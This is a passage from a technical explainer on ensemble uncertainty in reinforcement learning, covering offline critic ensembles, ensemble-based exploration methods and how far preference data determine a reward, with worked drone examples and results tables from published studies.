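where $\beta$ is negative and sets the strength of the penalty directly. In most tests they used $-4$ or $-8$. To subtract four standard deviations by taking a minimum, SAC-N would need about 19,000 critics according to the formula above. Penalties this large also suggest that the raw spread is not a calibrated error bar, since one or two standard deviations would be plenty if it were.

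MSG made the most difference in D4RL's mazes. In the recordings, a four-legged robot runs along arbitrary paths, and the only reward is 1 for reaching a distant corner. The policy has to join pieces of different runs, so the value estimate at the start depends on a long chain of later estimates.

| Maze dataset | CQL | IQL | MSG, 4 critics | MSG, 64 critics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium, play | 61.2 | 71.2 | 83.0 | 89.6 |
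| Medium, diverse | 53.7 | 70.0 | 83.0 | 88.6 |
| Large, play | 15.8 | 39.6 | 46.8 | 72.6 |
| Large, diverse | 14.9 | 47.5 | 58.2 | 71.4 |

IQL, the best earlier method, never estimates the value of unrecorded actions. The scores for CQL and IQL come from earlier publications, and Ghasemipour and colleagues could not reproduce CQL's maze results. Their comparison between versions of their own program is more convincing. When they replaced the separate targets with shared pessimistic ones, a two-line code change, the policies failed completely in the medium and large mazes with either 4 or 64 critics. They ran only two random seeds per setting for these versions, but the gap is too wide for that to matter much.

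The results on running and hopping robots are less clear. With four critics, a shared minimum did as well as MSG. With 64, its scores dropped significantly on 7 of 12 datasets, while MSG's stayed the same. This is hard to reconcile with SAC-N, which also uses a shared minimum and did best on the hopper with hundreds of critics. The two teams used different implementations and tuned different settings, and An and colleagues chose the number of critics for each dataset. They did not test the mazes, so their success does not show that shared targets work when value has to propagate over many steps.

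Independent targets do not help when the dataset is too narrow. If it contains only expert behavior, the critics have never been trained on a bad action, and nothing in the data makes their disagreement about one useful. Ghasemipour and colleagues found that on such data MSG sometimes needed an extra term, similar to CQL's, that lowers the values of the policy's actions relative to the recorded ones. The term also helped with robots that fall over after small mistakes. In one of the large mazes, where the data were more varied, the best setting left the term out, so disagreement was the only source of caution.

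### Can the critics share weights?

Training separate networks takes a lot of compute. In runtime tests by Ghasemipour and colleagues, MSG with 64 critics completed about a ninth as many training steps per second as a single network. They therefore tried three designs that need less compute and had worked well for classifiers. *Multi-head* ensembles share everything except the last layer, as DivDis does. *MIMO* (multi-input, multi-output) ensembles pass several copies of the input through one network to produce several predictions. *Batch ensembles* share one weight matrix per layer, with small adjustments for each member.

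Batch ensembles were the best of the three designs on the running and hopping robots. In the mazes, all three failed for most settings, with both 4 and 64 members, possibly because members that share weights also share errors, and separate targets help only if the errors already differ. A design that gives good uncertainty estimates for photographs may not do so for long-run value.

A later design looks more promising at first sight. Nguyen, Luu and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Aware Rank-One MIMO Q Network Framework for Accelerated Offline Reinforcement Learning*, build the weights of critic $k$ from a shared matrix $W$ and two vectors of its own:

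$$W_k = W\circ(v_k s_k^\top)$$

The symbol $\circ$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The product $v_k s_k^\top$ is a full-sized matrix, but we only need to store the two vectors. For a layer with 256 inputs and 256 outputs, ten separate critics need 655,360 weights, while this design needs 70,656, about 8% more than one critic. Each critic's vectors start as random patterns of $+1$ and $-1$, so the critics differ from the start.

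On 15 of D4RL's datasets for running and hopping robots, the method averaged 83.6. It took 17.8 seconds per thousand training steps on a hopper dataset, compared with 32.4 for CQL and 103 for PBRL, another ensemble method. It is faster partly because it updates the policy only half as often as the critics. Nguyen and colleagues list EDAC at 71.2, but that score is for a version limited to ten critics. The scores that An and colleagues published for the full version average about 82.9 on the same 15 datasets, so the method's main achievement is matching the best earlier scores in much less training time.

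Nguyen and colleagues build on the batch ensemble, which had already done well on these robot tasks but failed in the mazes. They tested only on the robot tasks and used a shared minimum target, so we don't know whether their additions would solve the maze problem.

Their results also show how unstable a shared minimum can be. On one walking-robot dataset, they varied the number of critics and recorded both the score and the average estimated value of the policy's actions:

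| Critics | Score | Average estimated value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 300,000,000,000 |
| 5 | 92.9 | 410 |
| 10 | 112.8 | 373 |
| 15 | 23 | −5,000,000 |
| 20 | 0.4 | −2,000,000,000,000 |

Critics' value estimates are reused as training targets, so their errors can compound. With two critics, overestimates compound until the values explode, while with twenty, the penalties compound and drive the values down without limit. A classifier's outputs are never reused as training targets, so having too many or too few members would only make it slightly better or worse calibrated.

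### Worst cases that no critic predicts

Taking the lowest estimate for each action separately can also produce a combination of values that no critic predicts. Suppose the drone must fly left or right around a hill, and the wind makes one side much worse. One critic values left at 10 and right at 2, and the other values left at 2 and right at 10. SAC-N assigns both directions the minimum, 2, as if both sides were bad. But by either critic's estimates, choosing a direction at random is worth 6 on average.

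Chenreddy and Delage (2026), in *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, address this with an algorithm called ERSAC, for tasks with a limited number of distinct actions. It treats the values of all the actions in a state as one vector $q$ and defines a set $\mathcal U(s')$ of plausible vectors. The target uses the worst vector in the set for the policy as a whole:

$$r + \gamma\min_{q\in\mathcal U(s')}\sum_{a'}\pi(a'\mid s')\,q(a')$$

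(A bonus for varied actions, which SAC-N also has, is left out here.) If the set is a box that spans each action's full range of estimates, the result is SAC-N, and random choice is worth 2 in the example. If the set contains only the critics' own vectors and mixtures of them, random choice is worth 6. A third option is an ellipsoid around the critics' mean vector $\mu$, which gives the policy a worst-case value of

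$$\pi^\top\mu - \Upsilon\sqrt{\pi^\top\Sigma\,\pi}$$

Here $\Sigma$ contains the variances and covariances of the action values across critics, and $\Upsilon$ sets the size of the ellipsoid. In the example, the two actions' values move in exactly opposite directions, so the penalty for choosing at random is zero. Setting $\Upsilon$ so that the ellipsoid covers 90% of the critics worked better than covering all of them, probably because it leaves out extreme critics.

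The new sets helped most when data were scarce. On 1,000 recorded steps of a lunar-landing game, SAC-N scored 69 and the 90% ellipsoid scored 97. With 100,000 steps, the scores were 98 and 104. On the smallest dataset from a simple river-swimming task, they were 47 and 60, a gain of about 28%. Chenreddy and Delage report gains of up to 75% on such simple tasks, but 28% is the largest in their averages across behavior policies. They also replaced the ensemble with an *epinet*, a single network with an extra random input that makes its output vary. It did about as well with less computation and ranked among the top three methods on all five Atari games they tried.

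The datasets in these experiments reflect the caution of whoever produced them. In one task, an operator decides when to replace an aging machine. A cautious operator replaces it early, so even a long record contains little data about old machines. This is a milder version of the problem with the collection of cows on grass. The policies that produced the data took a random action 10% of the time, so a long enough record eventually contains the missing cases. This is consistent with the finding that the methods converge as the datasets grow. It also means that the experiments do not test a case where the question would stay unresolved however much data was collected.

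ERSAC also leaves the problem of shared targets unsolved. All its critics train towards the same number, and Chenreddy and Delage note that without additional regularization, the loss may have a solution in which the critics become identical, leaving no disagreement between them.

### Predicting the next state instead

A developer can avoid learning from estimates by training an ensemble of *dynamics models*, which predict what happens after one action, such as where the drone will be after turning left. The correct answer is the next state in the record, so the training is ordinary supervised learning. The developer can check the members' accuracy and disagreement against held-out flights, which is impossible for value functions when nobody knows the true long-run value.

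PETS, which Chua, Calandra and colleagues introduced in 2018, uses an ensemble of such models to plan. MOPO, from 2020, applies the idea to offline learning. As An and colleagues describe it, MOPO measures the uncertainty of the models' predictions and penalizes the policy for going where that uncertainty is high.

Long-run value still depends on many predictions in a row. The algorithm estimates it by feeding each predicted state back into the model, so errors build up during this simulation instead of during training. If each model simulates its own 100-step flight, the spread at the end reflects the whole flight, but most of that spread is lost if the models share one path and the algorithm averages their predictions after every step.

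Results for MOPO are mixed. In the comparison by Nguyen and colleagues, which takes its scores from earlier work, MOPO scored highest on medium-quality recordings of the running robot (73.1, against 68.6 for their own method). On the equivalent hopper recordings, it scored 38.3, against 93.2 for their method. They attribute MOPO's weaker results to the difficulty of modeling the dynamics accurately.

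A dynamics ensemble can face the same ambiguity as a classifier. Suppose the drone has flown over sand only in hot weather and over grass only in cool weather, and it climbed more slowly over sand. Hot air is thinner, so the cause could be the heat, but a model based on the ground fits the record equally well. If heat is the cause but every member relies on the color of the ground, the members will agree on the wrong prediction for a cool day in the desert.

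## What happens when the ensemble chooses its own training data?

A supervised ensemble's predictions do not change its training set, but an agent that learns as it acts collects its own data. If disagreement among the ensemble's members reveals a gap in that data, the agent can act to fill it. But it has no reason to do so where all the members share the same error.

Many agents explore without using uncertainty. Under the *ε-greedy* rule, the agent usually takes the action with the highest estimated value, but with a small probability ε takes a random one. In *Value Bonuses using Ensemble Errors for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, Wahab, Kumaraswamy and White (2026) note that such simple rules are still widely used, and suggest that many alternatives don't fit the underlying learning algorithm or require too many design choices.

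### Following one member for a whole flight

Suppose a large herd grazes 20 steps away across a desert. Each step over sand uses some battery, and at every step the drone either flies on or turns back. If it chooses at random, the chance of flying on 20 times in a row is about one in a million. If its current estimates favor turning back and it follows the ε-greedy rule with ε = 0.1, it flies on with probability 5% at each step, and the chance of crossing is about one in $10^{26}$.

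Suppose the drone has ten value functions, and only one of them gives flying on the highest value at every step. If the drone picks one of the ten at random before takeoff and follows it for the whole flight, it reaches the herd on one flight in ten. If it picks again at every step, it has to draw that same value function 20 times in a row to get there. If it follows a majority vote, it never reaches the herd.

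*Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN* (Osband, Blundell and colleagues, 2016) turned this idea into an algorithm. DQN, or deep Q-network, is an earlier method that learned to play Atari games with a single value network. Bootstrapped DQN gives the network several heads on top of shared layers. At the start of each episode, such as one flight or one game, it picks a head at random and takes that head's highest-rated action at every step. All the heads can train on the resulting data, whichever head chose the actions. This approximates *Thompson sampling*, a rule from 1933 that chooses each option with the probability that it is the best.

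A head can develop a plan for the whole crossing from a high estimate at a single step. Suppose the drone has reached step 12 several times but has never flown on from there. If one head happens to assign a high value to flying on, that value spreads back towards the start through the head's own target values. The next time the drone follows this head, it flies to step 12 and keeps going. Osband and colleagues call this *deep exploration*, because the agent takes many uninformative steps to reach an informative one.

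They tested it on a chain of $N$ states with a modest reward that is easy to find and a much better one at the far end. They give a lower bound for any method that does not plan its exploration over several steps, which needs at least

$$99 + 2^{N-11}$$

episodes on average to learn the best policy. For 20 states this is 611 episodes, and for 30 states it is over 500,000. Each method had 2,000 episodes. Bootstrapped DQN's learning time grew slowly as the chains got longer. The ε-greedy rule, a majority vote of the heads and a version that picked a new head at every step all failed on long chains, even though they used the same network design.

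The gains on 49 Atari games were smaller. With ten heads, Bootstrapped DQN reached human-level scores about 30% faster than DQN on average, but their best scores were roughly similar. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, where rewards are very rare, DQN found no reward in 200 million frames. Bootstrapped DQN reached the first key after 20 million frames but did not properly learn from that success.

Resampling made little difference on Atari, so the main experiments trained every head on all the data. Osband and colleagues attribute the remaining variety among the heads to their random starting weights and to each head having its own targets, which can enlarge small initial differences. The trained heads agreed on an action when one was clearly crucial and differed when the choice mattered less. So disagreement about which action is best doesn't always signal danger, since several actions may be about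 equally good.

### When every member predicts zero

Random starting weights may not be enough if the agent has never received a reward. Zero is then the correct prediction for everything it has seen, and the simplest rule that fits is to predict zero everywhere. Resampling can't help, just as it couldn't with the cows on grass. The members agree about the desert even though none of them has data from it, so the drone has no incentive to explore there.

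Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, keep the members apart by adding a fixed random function to each one:

$$Q_k(s,a) = f_k(s,a) + \beta\,p_k(s,a)$$

Here $f_k$ is an ordinary trainable network, $p_k$ is a second network whose random weights never change, and $\beta$ sets its strength. Training adjusts $f_k$ so that the sum $Q_k$ moves towards its target value:

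$$\Big(r + \gamma\max_{a'}Q_k(s',a') - Q_k(s,a)\Big)^2$$

Suppose the drone has flown only over grass and found nothing, and $\beta = 1$. One member's random function is 2 over grass and 3 over sand. For the member to predict zero over grass, its trainable network must output −2 there. If the network also outputs −2 over sand, the member predicts 1 for sand. Another member's random function is 1 over grass and −1 over sand. If its trainable network outputs −1 over both, it predicts −2 for sand. The two members' predictions match over grass, where they have data, but differ over sand. When the drone follows the first member, it flies to the desert to collect a reward that may not exist. If it finds nothing, that member's estimate for sand falls to zero as well.

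For linear models with normally distributed noise, the method draws exact samples from the Bayesian posterior if suitable noise is added to the training labels. There is no such proof for deep networks, so the case for using the method on them depends on experiments.

The main experiment used a grid of $N$ by $N$ squares. The agent starts in the top left corner and falls one row per step, moving left or right as it falls. Which of the two actions moves it right varies from square to square. Each move to the right carries a penalty of $0.01/N$, and the only reward, 1, is at the far right. The best policy moves right every time and has a return of 0.99, while every other policy has a return of zero or less. A cautious agent therefore learns from the small penalties to stop moving right.

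Osband and colleagues compared three kinds of ensemble, each with 20 members, on grids of up to 60 rows. One had no added prior, one penalized weights for moving away from their random starting values, and one used the fixed random functions. All three did far better than the ε-greedy rule, but only the ensemble with random functions learned on large grids. Its learning time grew roughly as $N^3$, so doubling the grid from 30 to 60 rows would multiply the learning time by about 8. The same doubling would increase the time for undirected exploration, which grows as $2^N$, about a billionfold.

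They found the same advantage in a task where a cart must swing up a pole and balance it. The agent lost points for moving the cart and earned a reward only when the pole was upright and centered. The ensemble with random functions was the only method in the comparison that ever scored above zero.

This disagreement comes partly from the developer's design choices. Its size over sand depends on $\beta$, the shape of the random functions, and how the trainable networks generalize from grass. The disagreement is useful for exploration because it shrinks once the agent has visited a place, but its size before then does not measure how wrong the estimate is.

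### Telling useful uncertainty from noise

An exploring agent should ignore uncertainty that a visit would not reduce. *Epistemic Neural Networks* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) proposes identifying such uncertainty with *joint predictions*, which give probabilities for several labels at once. Suppose a network gives a drawing a 50% chance of being labeled "rabbit" and a 50% chance of "duck". If people are evenly divided, the labels from two randomly chosen people will match half the time. If everyone would choose the same label but the network is uncertain which one, the two labels will always match. Both cases give the same prediction for a single label, so only the joint prediction can distinguish them.

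An *epistemic neural network* can express this difference because its output $f(x,z)$ depends on an extra random input, the index $z$. Its joint prediction averages over the index only after multiplying the probabilities of the individual labels:

$$P(y_1,\dots,y_\tau) = \int P(dz)\prod_{t=1}^{\tau}P(y_t \mid x_t,z)$$

An ensemble is a special case in which $z$ is the index of a randomly chosen member. If two members both give "rabbit" a probability of 0.5, each of the four pairs of labels has probability 0.25. If one member gives "rabbit" a probability of 1 and the other gives it 0, the two matching pairs each have probability 0.5.

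*Approximate Thompson Sampling via Epistemic Neural Networks* (2023) gives an example where this affects the choice of action. An agent can pull any of ten levers. Nine of them give a reward of 1 half the time, at random. The tenth either always gives a reward of 1 or never does, with equal odds. The expected reward for a single pull is 0.5 for every lever, so an agent that only predicts single rewards has no reason to prefer the tenth. But the agent should try the tenth first, because if it gives a reward, the agent can keep pulling it, and if it doesn't, the agent has lost only one turn.

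Training a large ensemble to get good joint predictions is expensive. Osband and colleagues therefore designed the *epinet*, a small network that adds index-dependent variation to an ordinary network:

$$f(x,z) = \mu(x) + \sigma^L(\phi(x),z) + \sigma^P(\phi(x),z)$$

Here $\mu$ is the ordinary network, $\phi(x)$ contains features from inside it, $\sigma^L$ is trainable, and $\sigma^P$ is a fixed random function like those above. On ImageNet, a network with an epinet made better joint predictions than an ensemble of 100 networks, with fewer parameters than two of the ensemble's members. *Approximate Thompson Sampling via Epistemic Neural Networks* extended the comparison to small lever-pulling and reinforcement learning tasks, where the epinet matched large ensembles with a tiny fraction of the computation. Methods with better joint predictions also tended to make better decisions.

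The savings come from sharing features, so an epinet, like ensemble members built on one pretrained network, can't recover anything about the animal that $\phi(x)$ leaves out.

### Learning mostly from other members' flights

When ten members take turns, each controls only a tenth of the episodes but trains on all of them. Lin, D'Oro and colleagues (2024), in *The Curse of Diversity in Ensemble-Based Exploration*, found that this can make the members much worse. They compared ensembles of ten with single agents that had the same design and trained on the same total amount of experience. They used 55 Atari games and four tasks in the MuJoCo physics simulator, where a simulated body learns to move. The individual members did worse than the single agents in most of the games and three of the four simulator tasks.

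Earlier work had mostly missed this because it reported the combined ensemble's score, and combining the members by majority vote, or by averaging their actions in the simulator tasks, often made up for the loss. In most games where the voting ensemble beat the single agent, its individual members did significantly worse than that agent. Much of the benefit that people had credited to better exploration in those games therefore came from voting.

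To find the cause, Lin and colleagues trained pairs of agents on the same data. In each pair, one agent controlled 90% of the episodes and the other 10%. The agent that was rarely in control did far worse, so the data alone could not explain the difference. The gap was about as large as the one between single agents and ensemble members, and the two gaps tended to be large in the same games.

A likely reason is that an agent corrects its overestimates by acting on them. If one member overrates landing on a steep slope, the other nine may have no reason to try it, so their flights lack the data to correct that estimate. A supervised ensemble does not have this problem, because labels are equally informative for every member, whoever collected them.

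Wider experience still appears to help. Members of the ten-agent ensembles did better than the agent that controlled 10% of the episodes in a pair, even though their data came from more varied policies. Lin and colleagues think this extra coverage probably helped, but they did not test its effect separately.

Several simple remedies were disappointing. Storing more past experience helped in two of the simulator tasks but mostly didn't help in the four Atari games tested. Using fewer members or sharing more layers improved the individual members but made them more alike, which reduced the benefit of voting.

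A remedy called CERL (cross-ensemble representation learning) worked better. Each member keeps its own network but has extra outputs that learn to predict the other members' value functions. If $Q_i^j$ is member $i$'s prediction of member $j$'s values, its target is

$$r + \gamma Q_j^j(s',a'_j)$$

where $a'_j$ is the action that member $j$ would take next. Only the main output $Q_i^i$ guides member $i$'s behavior. The extra outputs force its internal features to represent situations that matter to the others. On the simulated humanoid, with a small store of past experience, CERL cut the gap between a single agent and an ensemble member from roughly 3,000 points to about 500. With voting or averaging, it also gave the best overall results on both Atari and the simulator. For the Atari networks it added at most 5% to the number of parameters, although the members still need separate networks,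 which may be impractical for very large models.

### Policy heads that become identical

An ensemble can also lose its variety because its members receive the same training signal. In *Can K Heads Explore Better Than One in Online Reinforcement Learning?*, listed at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), Jha, Kar and colleagues describe how this happens with generative policies. Such a policy turns random noise into an action over several steps, as an image generator turns noise into a picture. Researchers often train it on sampled actions, giving more weight to those with a high estimated value.

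Suppose several policy heads share one value network, and that network gives flying right four times the weight of flying left. Every head then learns to fly right four times as often as left. The weights are identical for all heads, so their expected updates push them towards the same function. Training each head on a different sample of the data doesn't prevent this, because it only changes how much of the same signal each head receives. Jha and colleagues prove this and note that it does not affect ordinary policy ensembles, which output the mean and spread of a normal distribution.

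Their remedy, ESAC, gives every policy head its own value network, so the heads can learn to prefer different actions. They also score candidate actions by how much the heads disagree over the whole process of turning noise into an action. During training, they adjust this bonus for disagreement according to how well it tracks the value networks' uncertainty. They report consistent gains over the single-policy method on simulated movement tasks, with the largest where directed exploration matters most.

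### Three ways for an exploration signal to fail

Separate value functions and random priors do not guarantee good exploration. Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues identify further problems in *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (September 2026), involving how networks represent uncertainty, how they pass it back from later states, and how the policy learns to pursue it. Their algorithm, DEVOTE, has a remedy for each.

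The representation problem is that random networks make poor priors. On an artificial regression task, a plain ten-member ensemble and an ensemble with ordinary random networks as priors both became too certain in the gaps between clusters of training points. The random networks' outputs were nearly straight lines, so fitting the data on either side of a gap also determined the predictions inside it. DEVOTE instead builds each prior from many random cosine waves. The developer chooses a length scale, which sets how quickly the waves change and therefore how far from the data the members start to differ.

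Adding a prior also disturbs value learning. Rearranging the loss shows that the trainable network learns from an altered reward,

$$r + \gamma g(s',a') - g(s,a)$$

where $g$ is the fixed random prior. If the true reward is 0, $\gamma$ is 0.9, and the prior has the value 2 now and −1 at the next step, the network receives a reward of −2.9. DEVOTE avoids this noise by using separate networks. A base network learns the value of the real rewards. A corrector $c$ learns to cancel the prior in places the agent has visited, so that $|g + c|$ is small there and usually larger elsewhere. A third network learns how much of this remaining novelty the agent can reach later. In a test on a fixed policy for the pole-balancing task, separating the signals in this way made the uncertainty estimates better at detecting unfamiliar states and more closely related to the actual error.

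The final algorithm passes back the absolute value of the remainder, because positive and negative remainders would otherwise cancel along a path. This improves exploration, but the result is a bonus for reachable novelty and no longer describes a range of plausible values.

The policy's goal also keeps changing. Once the drone has explored one valley, the bonus there disappears and the policy has to learn the way to the next. Networks that train for a long time on changing goals can lose their ability to adapt. In a maze test, a growing share of the network's units became almost inactive until exploration stalled. DEVOTE counters this by regularly mixing some fresh random weights into the exploration policy and the network that predicts future novelty. It does not do this to the base network, so the agent keeps what it has learned about real rewards.

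Diaz-Bone and colleagues tested DEVOTE in five environments, with five random seeds each. Three had no rewards, so the score there was the share of the environment the agent visited. DEVOTE covered more than every other method in a spiral maze and with a simulated cheetah, and it matched the best on DeepSea, a falling grid like the one from 2018 with 50 rows. In the other two, a four-legged robot had to get around a wall and a robot arm had to move an object to an unknown target. Both offered an easy reward that led to a dead end, and DEVOTE scored highest in both.

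In the comparison, an ensemble with ordinary random priors that followed one member per episode did well in the maze but brought little benefit elsewhere, including on DeepSea. Different conditions may explain the apparent conflict with the 2018 success on large grids. The new runs lasted 500,000 steps, or about 10,000 episodes if each takes 50 steps, while the earlier experiments allowed up to 500,000 episodes and used a different learning algorithm.

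Removing DEVOTE's parts one at a time showed that their importance depends on the task. Fresh weights mattered most in the spiral maze, where the edge of the explored area keeps moving. For the cheetah, the cosine prior and the separate networks mattered more. On DeepSea, where every square has its own input, almost any random prior worked.

All five environments gave the agent a compact list of numbers, such as positions and speeds, instead of camera images. The cosine prior assumes that inputs a short distance apart should have similar values, which is reasonable for positions but often wrong for pixels. A shadow can change thousands of pixels in a photograph of sand, while a small cow changes only a few, so a drone exploring with this prior might spend its flights photographing new shadows.

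## When do the data fail to determine the reward?

The drone in the earlier examples received a known reward, so its ensemble only had to estimate how much reward would follow each action. When nobody can write the reward down, developers infer it from people's behavior or judgments. Several rewards may then fit the same data, much as several rules fit the pictures of cows on grass. But some of these rewards lead to the same behavior in every situation, so disagreement about the reward can be a false alarm.

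### Rewards that explain the same behavior

*Inverse reinforcement learning* tries to recover a reward from the behavior of an expert who is assumed to be maximizing it. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) showed that even complete knowledge of the expert's policy leaves a large set of possible rewards. The reward that is zero everywhere is always in this set, because every policy is optimal under it. Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward under which the expert's policy beats the alternatives by the largest margin. This selects a single reward but adds no information about what the expert wanted.

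Excluding the zero reward does not solve the problem. Doubling every reward leaves the best policy unchanged, and so does a less obvious change called *potential shaping*, which Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) describe in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. It assigns an arbitrary number $\Phi(s)$, the potential, to each state, with zero for final states. The new reward is

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

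Suppose the drone can be in three states: at its base, over the pasture, or landed, which ends the flight. From the base, it can land immediately for a reward of 5, or fly to the pasture for a reward of 0 and then photograph the herd and land for a reward of 10. Let $\gamma$ be 0.9, and let the potentials be 4 at the base, −10 over the pasture and 0 after landing.

| Step | Old reward | Calculation | New reward |
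|---|---|---|---|
| Base to pasture | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × (−10) − 4 | −13 |
| Pasture to landed | 10 | 10 + 0.9 × 0 + 10 | 20 |
| Base to landed | 5 | 5 + 0.9 × 0 − 4 | 1 |

Under the old reward, flying to the pasture has a value of 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 and landing immediately has a value of 5. Under the new reward, the values are −13 + 0.9 × 20 = 5 and 1. Both fall by 4, the potential of the base, so flying to the pasture is still better by 4. The same argument applies to any flight. The potential of each later state is added once and subtracted once, with the same discount, so it cancels and leaves only the starting potential, which is the same whatever the drone does.

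If one ensemble member learned the old reward and another the new one, their rewards would differ by 13, 10 and 4 on the three steps, but both members would recommend the same flight. Ng, Harada and Russell also prove that, without further knowledge of the environment, potential shaping and multiplication by a positive number are the only changes to the reward guaranteed to preserve the best policy.

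### Scores that shift from prompt to prompt

Comparisons between answers leave a similar freedom. Reward models for chatbots usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$ for prompt $x$ is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Only the difference between two scores for the same prompt appears here, so any amount $b(x)$ that depends on the prompt alone cancels when added to both scores. The statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, April 2026) therefore concludes that comparisons can identify only reward differences, and that developers must either fix a normalization or interpret the scores purely as comparisons.

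The two reward models below predict the same preferences. Both give a 73% chance that people prefer the first answer on question 1 and an 88% chance on question 2.

| | Model A | Model B | A, centered | B, centered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1, first answer | 2 | 7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Question 1, second answer | 1 | 6 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Question 2, first answer | 1 | −3 | 1 | 1 |
| Question 2, second answer | −1 | −5 | −1 | −1 |

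The models' raw scores differ by 5 on the first question and 4 on the second, but this apparent disagreement disappears when we subtract each model's average score for the question.

Arbitrary offsets can also distort a cautious score. Suppose model A scores two answers 2 and 1, while model C scores them 7 and 8. Taking the lowest score for each answer gives 2 and 1, so the first answer wins and C has no influence. Subtracting 10 from both of C's scores changes none of its predictions, but the lowest scores become −3 and −2, and the second answer wins. If each model's scores are centered first, the two answers tie.

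The offset is harmless when a developer trains a chatbot on a single reward model, because it raises the score of every possible answer to a prompt equally. Direct preference optimization, a popular training method, depends on this. It trains the chatbot on comparisons without a separate reward model, by expressing the reward through the chatbot's own probabilities. That expression contains a sum over all possible answers, which would be impractical to compute. But as Liu and colleagues explain, the sum depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared.

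The scale of the scores is less arbitrary than the offset. Under the formula above, doubling a difference of 1 raises the predicted preference from 73% to 88%, so enough data can rule out a wrong scale. But some models multiply the difference by a number representing each person's reliability. In those models, doubling every score and halving every reliability leaves the predictions unchanged, so an ensemble of them needs a common scale as well as a common zero.

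### When the ambiguity is harmless

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, give a general test for whether such ambiguity matters. Let $f(R)$ be the data that a reward $R$ would produce if the developer could collect an unlimited amount, and let $g(R)$ be what the developer wants to compute from it, such as the best policy. The ambiguity is harmless if, for every pair of rewards,

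$$f(R_1) = f(R_2) \;\Rightarrow\; g(R_1) = g(R_2)$$

The reward is then only *partially identifiable*, but all the rewards that fit the data give the same result.

Whether the data determine the reward depends on what people compare. If they judge only complete flights from the base, their comparisons cannot distinguish the two rewards in the drone example, because the pasture flight is better by 4 under both. Also comparing single steps would distinguish them, because photographing the herd and landing beats landing immediately by 5 under the old reward and by 19 under the new one. Skalse and colleagues prove that unlimited noisy comparisons of flight segments of every length determine the reward of every step possible in the environment.

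Noise in people's choices helps determine the reward. If people always pick the better flight, their choices show only the order of the outcomes. Suppose a crash is worth 0, a large herd 10, and a small herd something in between. The order is the same whether the small herd is worth 1 or 9. But the drone should choose a certain small herd over an even chance of a crash or a large herd, worth 5 on average, only if the small herd is worth 9. When people make more mistakes on close calls, as the Bradley–Terry model assumes, the rate of mistakes shows how far apart the outcomes are in value.

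Skalse and colleagues find that, for most of the other kinds of data they study, the ambiguity is harmless if the developer only wants the best policy for the environment that produced the data. It can do harm in a new environment. Suppose a drone can take a gusty route that ends on grass half the time and on sand the other half. One reward gives 5 for either ending, and another gives 10 for grass and 0 for sand. Both average 5, so both are consistent with the same choice of route. If the wind changes so that the route always ends on sand, the route is worth 5 under the first reward and 0 under the second. If the drone also has a safe alternative worth 3, it should take the gusty route under the first reward and the alternative under the second.

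Skalse and colleagues prove that this can happen for every action whose outcome probabilities change. For any values we choose for those actions in the new environment, some reward that fits an expert's policy in the old environment produces them. The proof relies on rewards that depend on where an action leads, as in the example. It shows only that a reward producing the chosen values exists, so a learner that favors simple rewards might do better in practice. The rest of their analysis assumes unlimited data and a correct model of how people choose, which both make the reward easier to identify than it would be in reality.

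Data from several environments can narrow the set of rewards that explain the demonstrations, because each environment rules out different ones. Without such data, a developer has to choose among the remaining rewards in some other way. Lazzati and Metelli propose a criterion for choosing which policy to deploy when those rewards lead to different policies in the new setting.

### Rewards that pass the test and fail in use

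In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) tested whether harmful ambiguity arises with ordinary neural networks. They call a reward *misidentified* if it predicts held-out preferences well but produces poor behavior when a policy maximizes it. They simulated three robot tasks: moving an arm to a target, feeding a person with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a person's arm. Each task had a known true reward, which they used to label 52,326 pairs of movements of varying quality. They trained a reward model on the labels, trained a policy on that model, and compared that policy with one trained on the true reward.

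| Task | Reward model's test accuracy | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In all three tasks, the learned reward was higher for the bad policy than for the good one (277 against 124 in the feeding task, for example), so the policies did not fail for lack of training.

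In that task, most of the recorded movements brought the spoon towards the mouth from the front. The reward model learned to favor a low signed difference between the positions of the spoon and the mouth, when it should have favored a short distance between them. Both measures rank movements in front of the face the same way. Behind the head, however, the signed difference keeps falling as the spoon moves further from the mouth, and the trained policy moved the spoon there. In the reaching task, fast joint movement was slightly correlated with high reward in the data. The trained arm folded up and spun at speeds absent from the data, earning a large reward from a feature that hardly mattered in training.

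Removing irrelevant inputs, such as joint speeds, greatly improved reaching but did not help feeding, where the robot needed the misleading input. Success at feeding also fell from 97.3% to 4.0% when the reward model could not observe the food, because the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99.0% of the time without observing the food, so that information was needed to learn the reward but not to do the task.

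Errors in the preference labels made the policies much worse while test accuracy stayed high. Some reward models with 99.5% accuracy on held-out preferences produced worse policies than others with 98.5%. The held-out movements came from the same source as the training movements, so they could not show how a reward model would score behavior that only the new policy produces.

In most of these cases, the competing rewards fit the data almost, but not exactly, equally well. Removing irrelevant inputs slightly improved test accuracy in the reaching task, which suggests that the data contained some evidence against the wrong reward. Learning from such weak evidence may require a very large dataset, as with rare pictures of cows on sand. An ensemble could reveal the problem in the feeding task only if some members learned the distance and others learned the signed difference.

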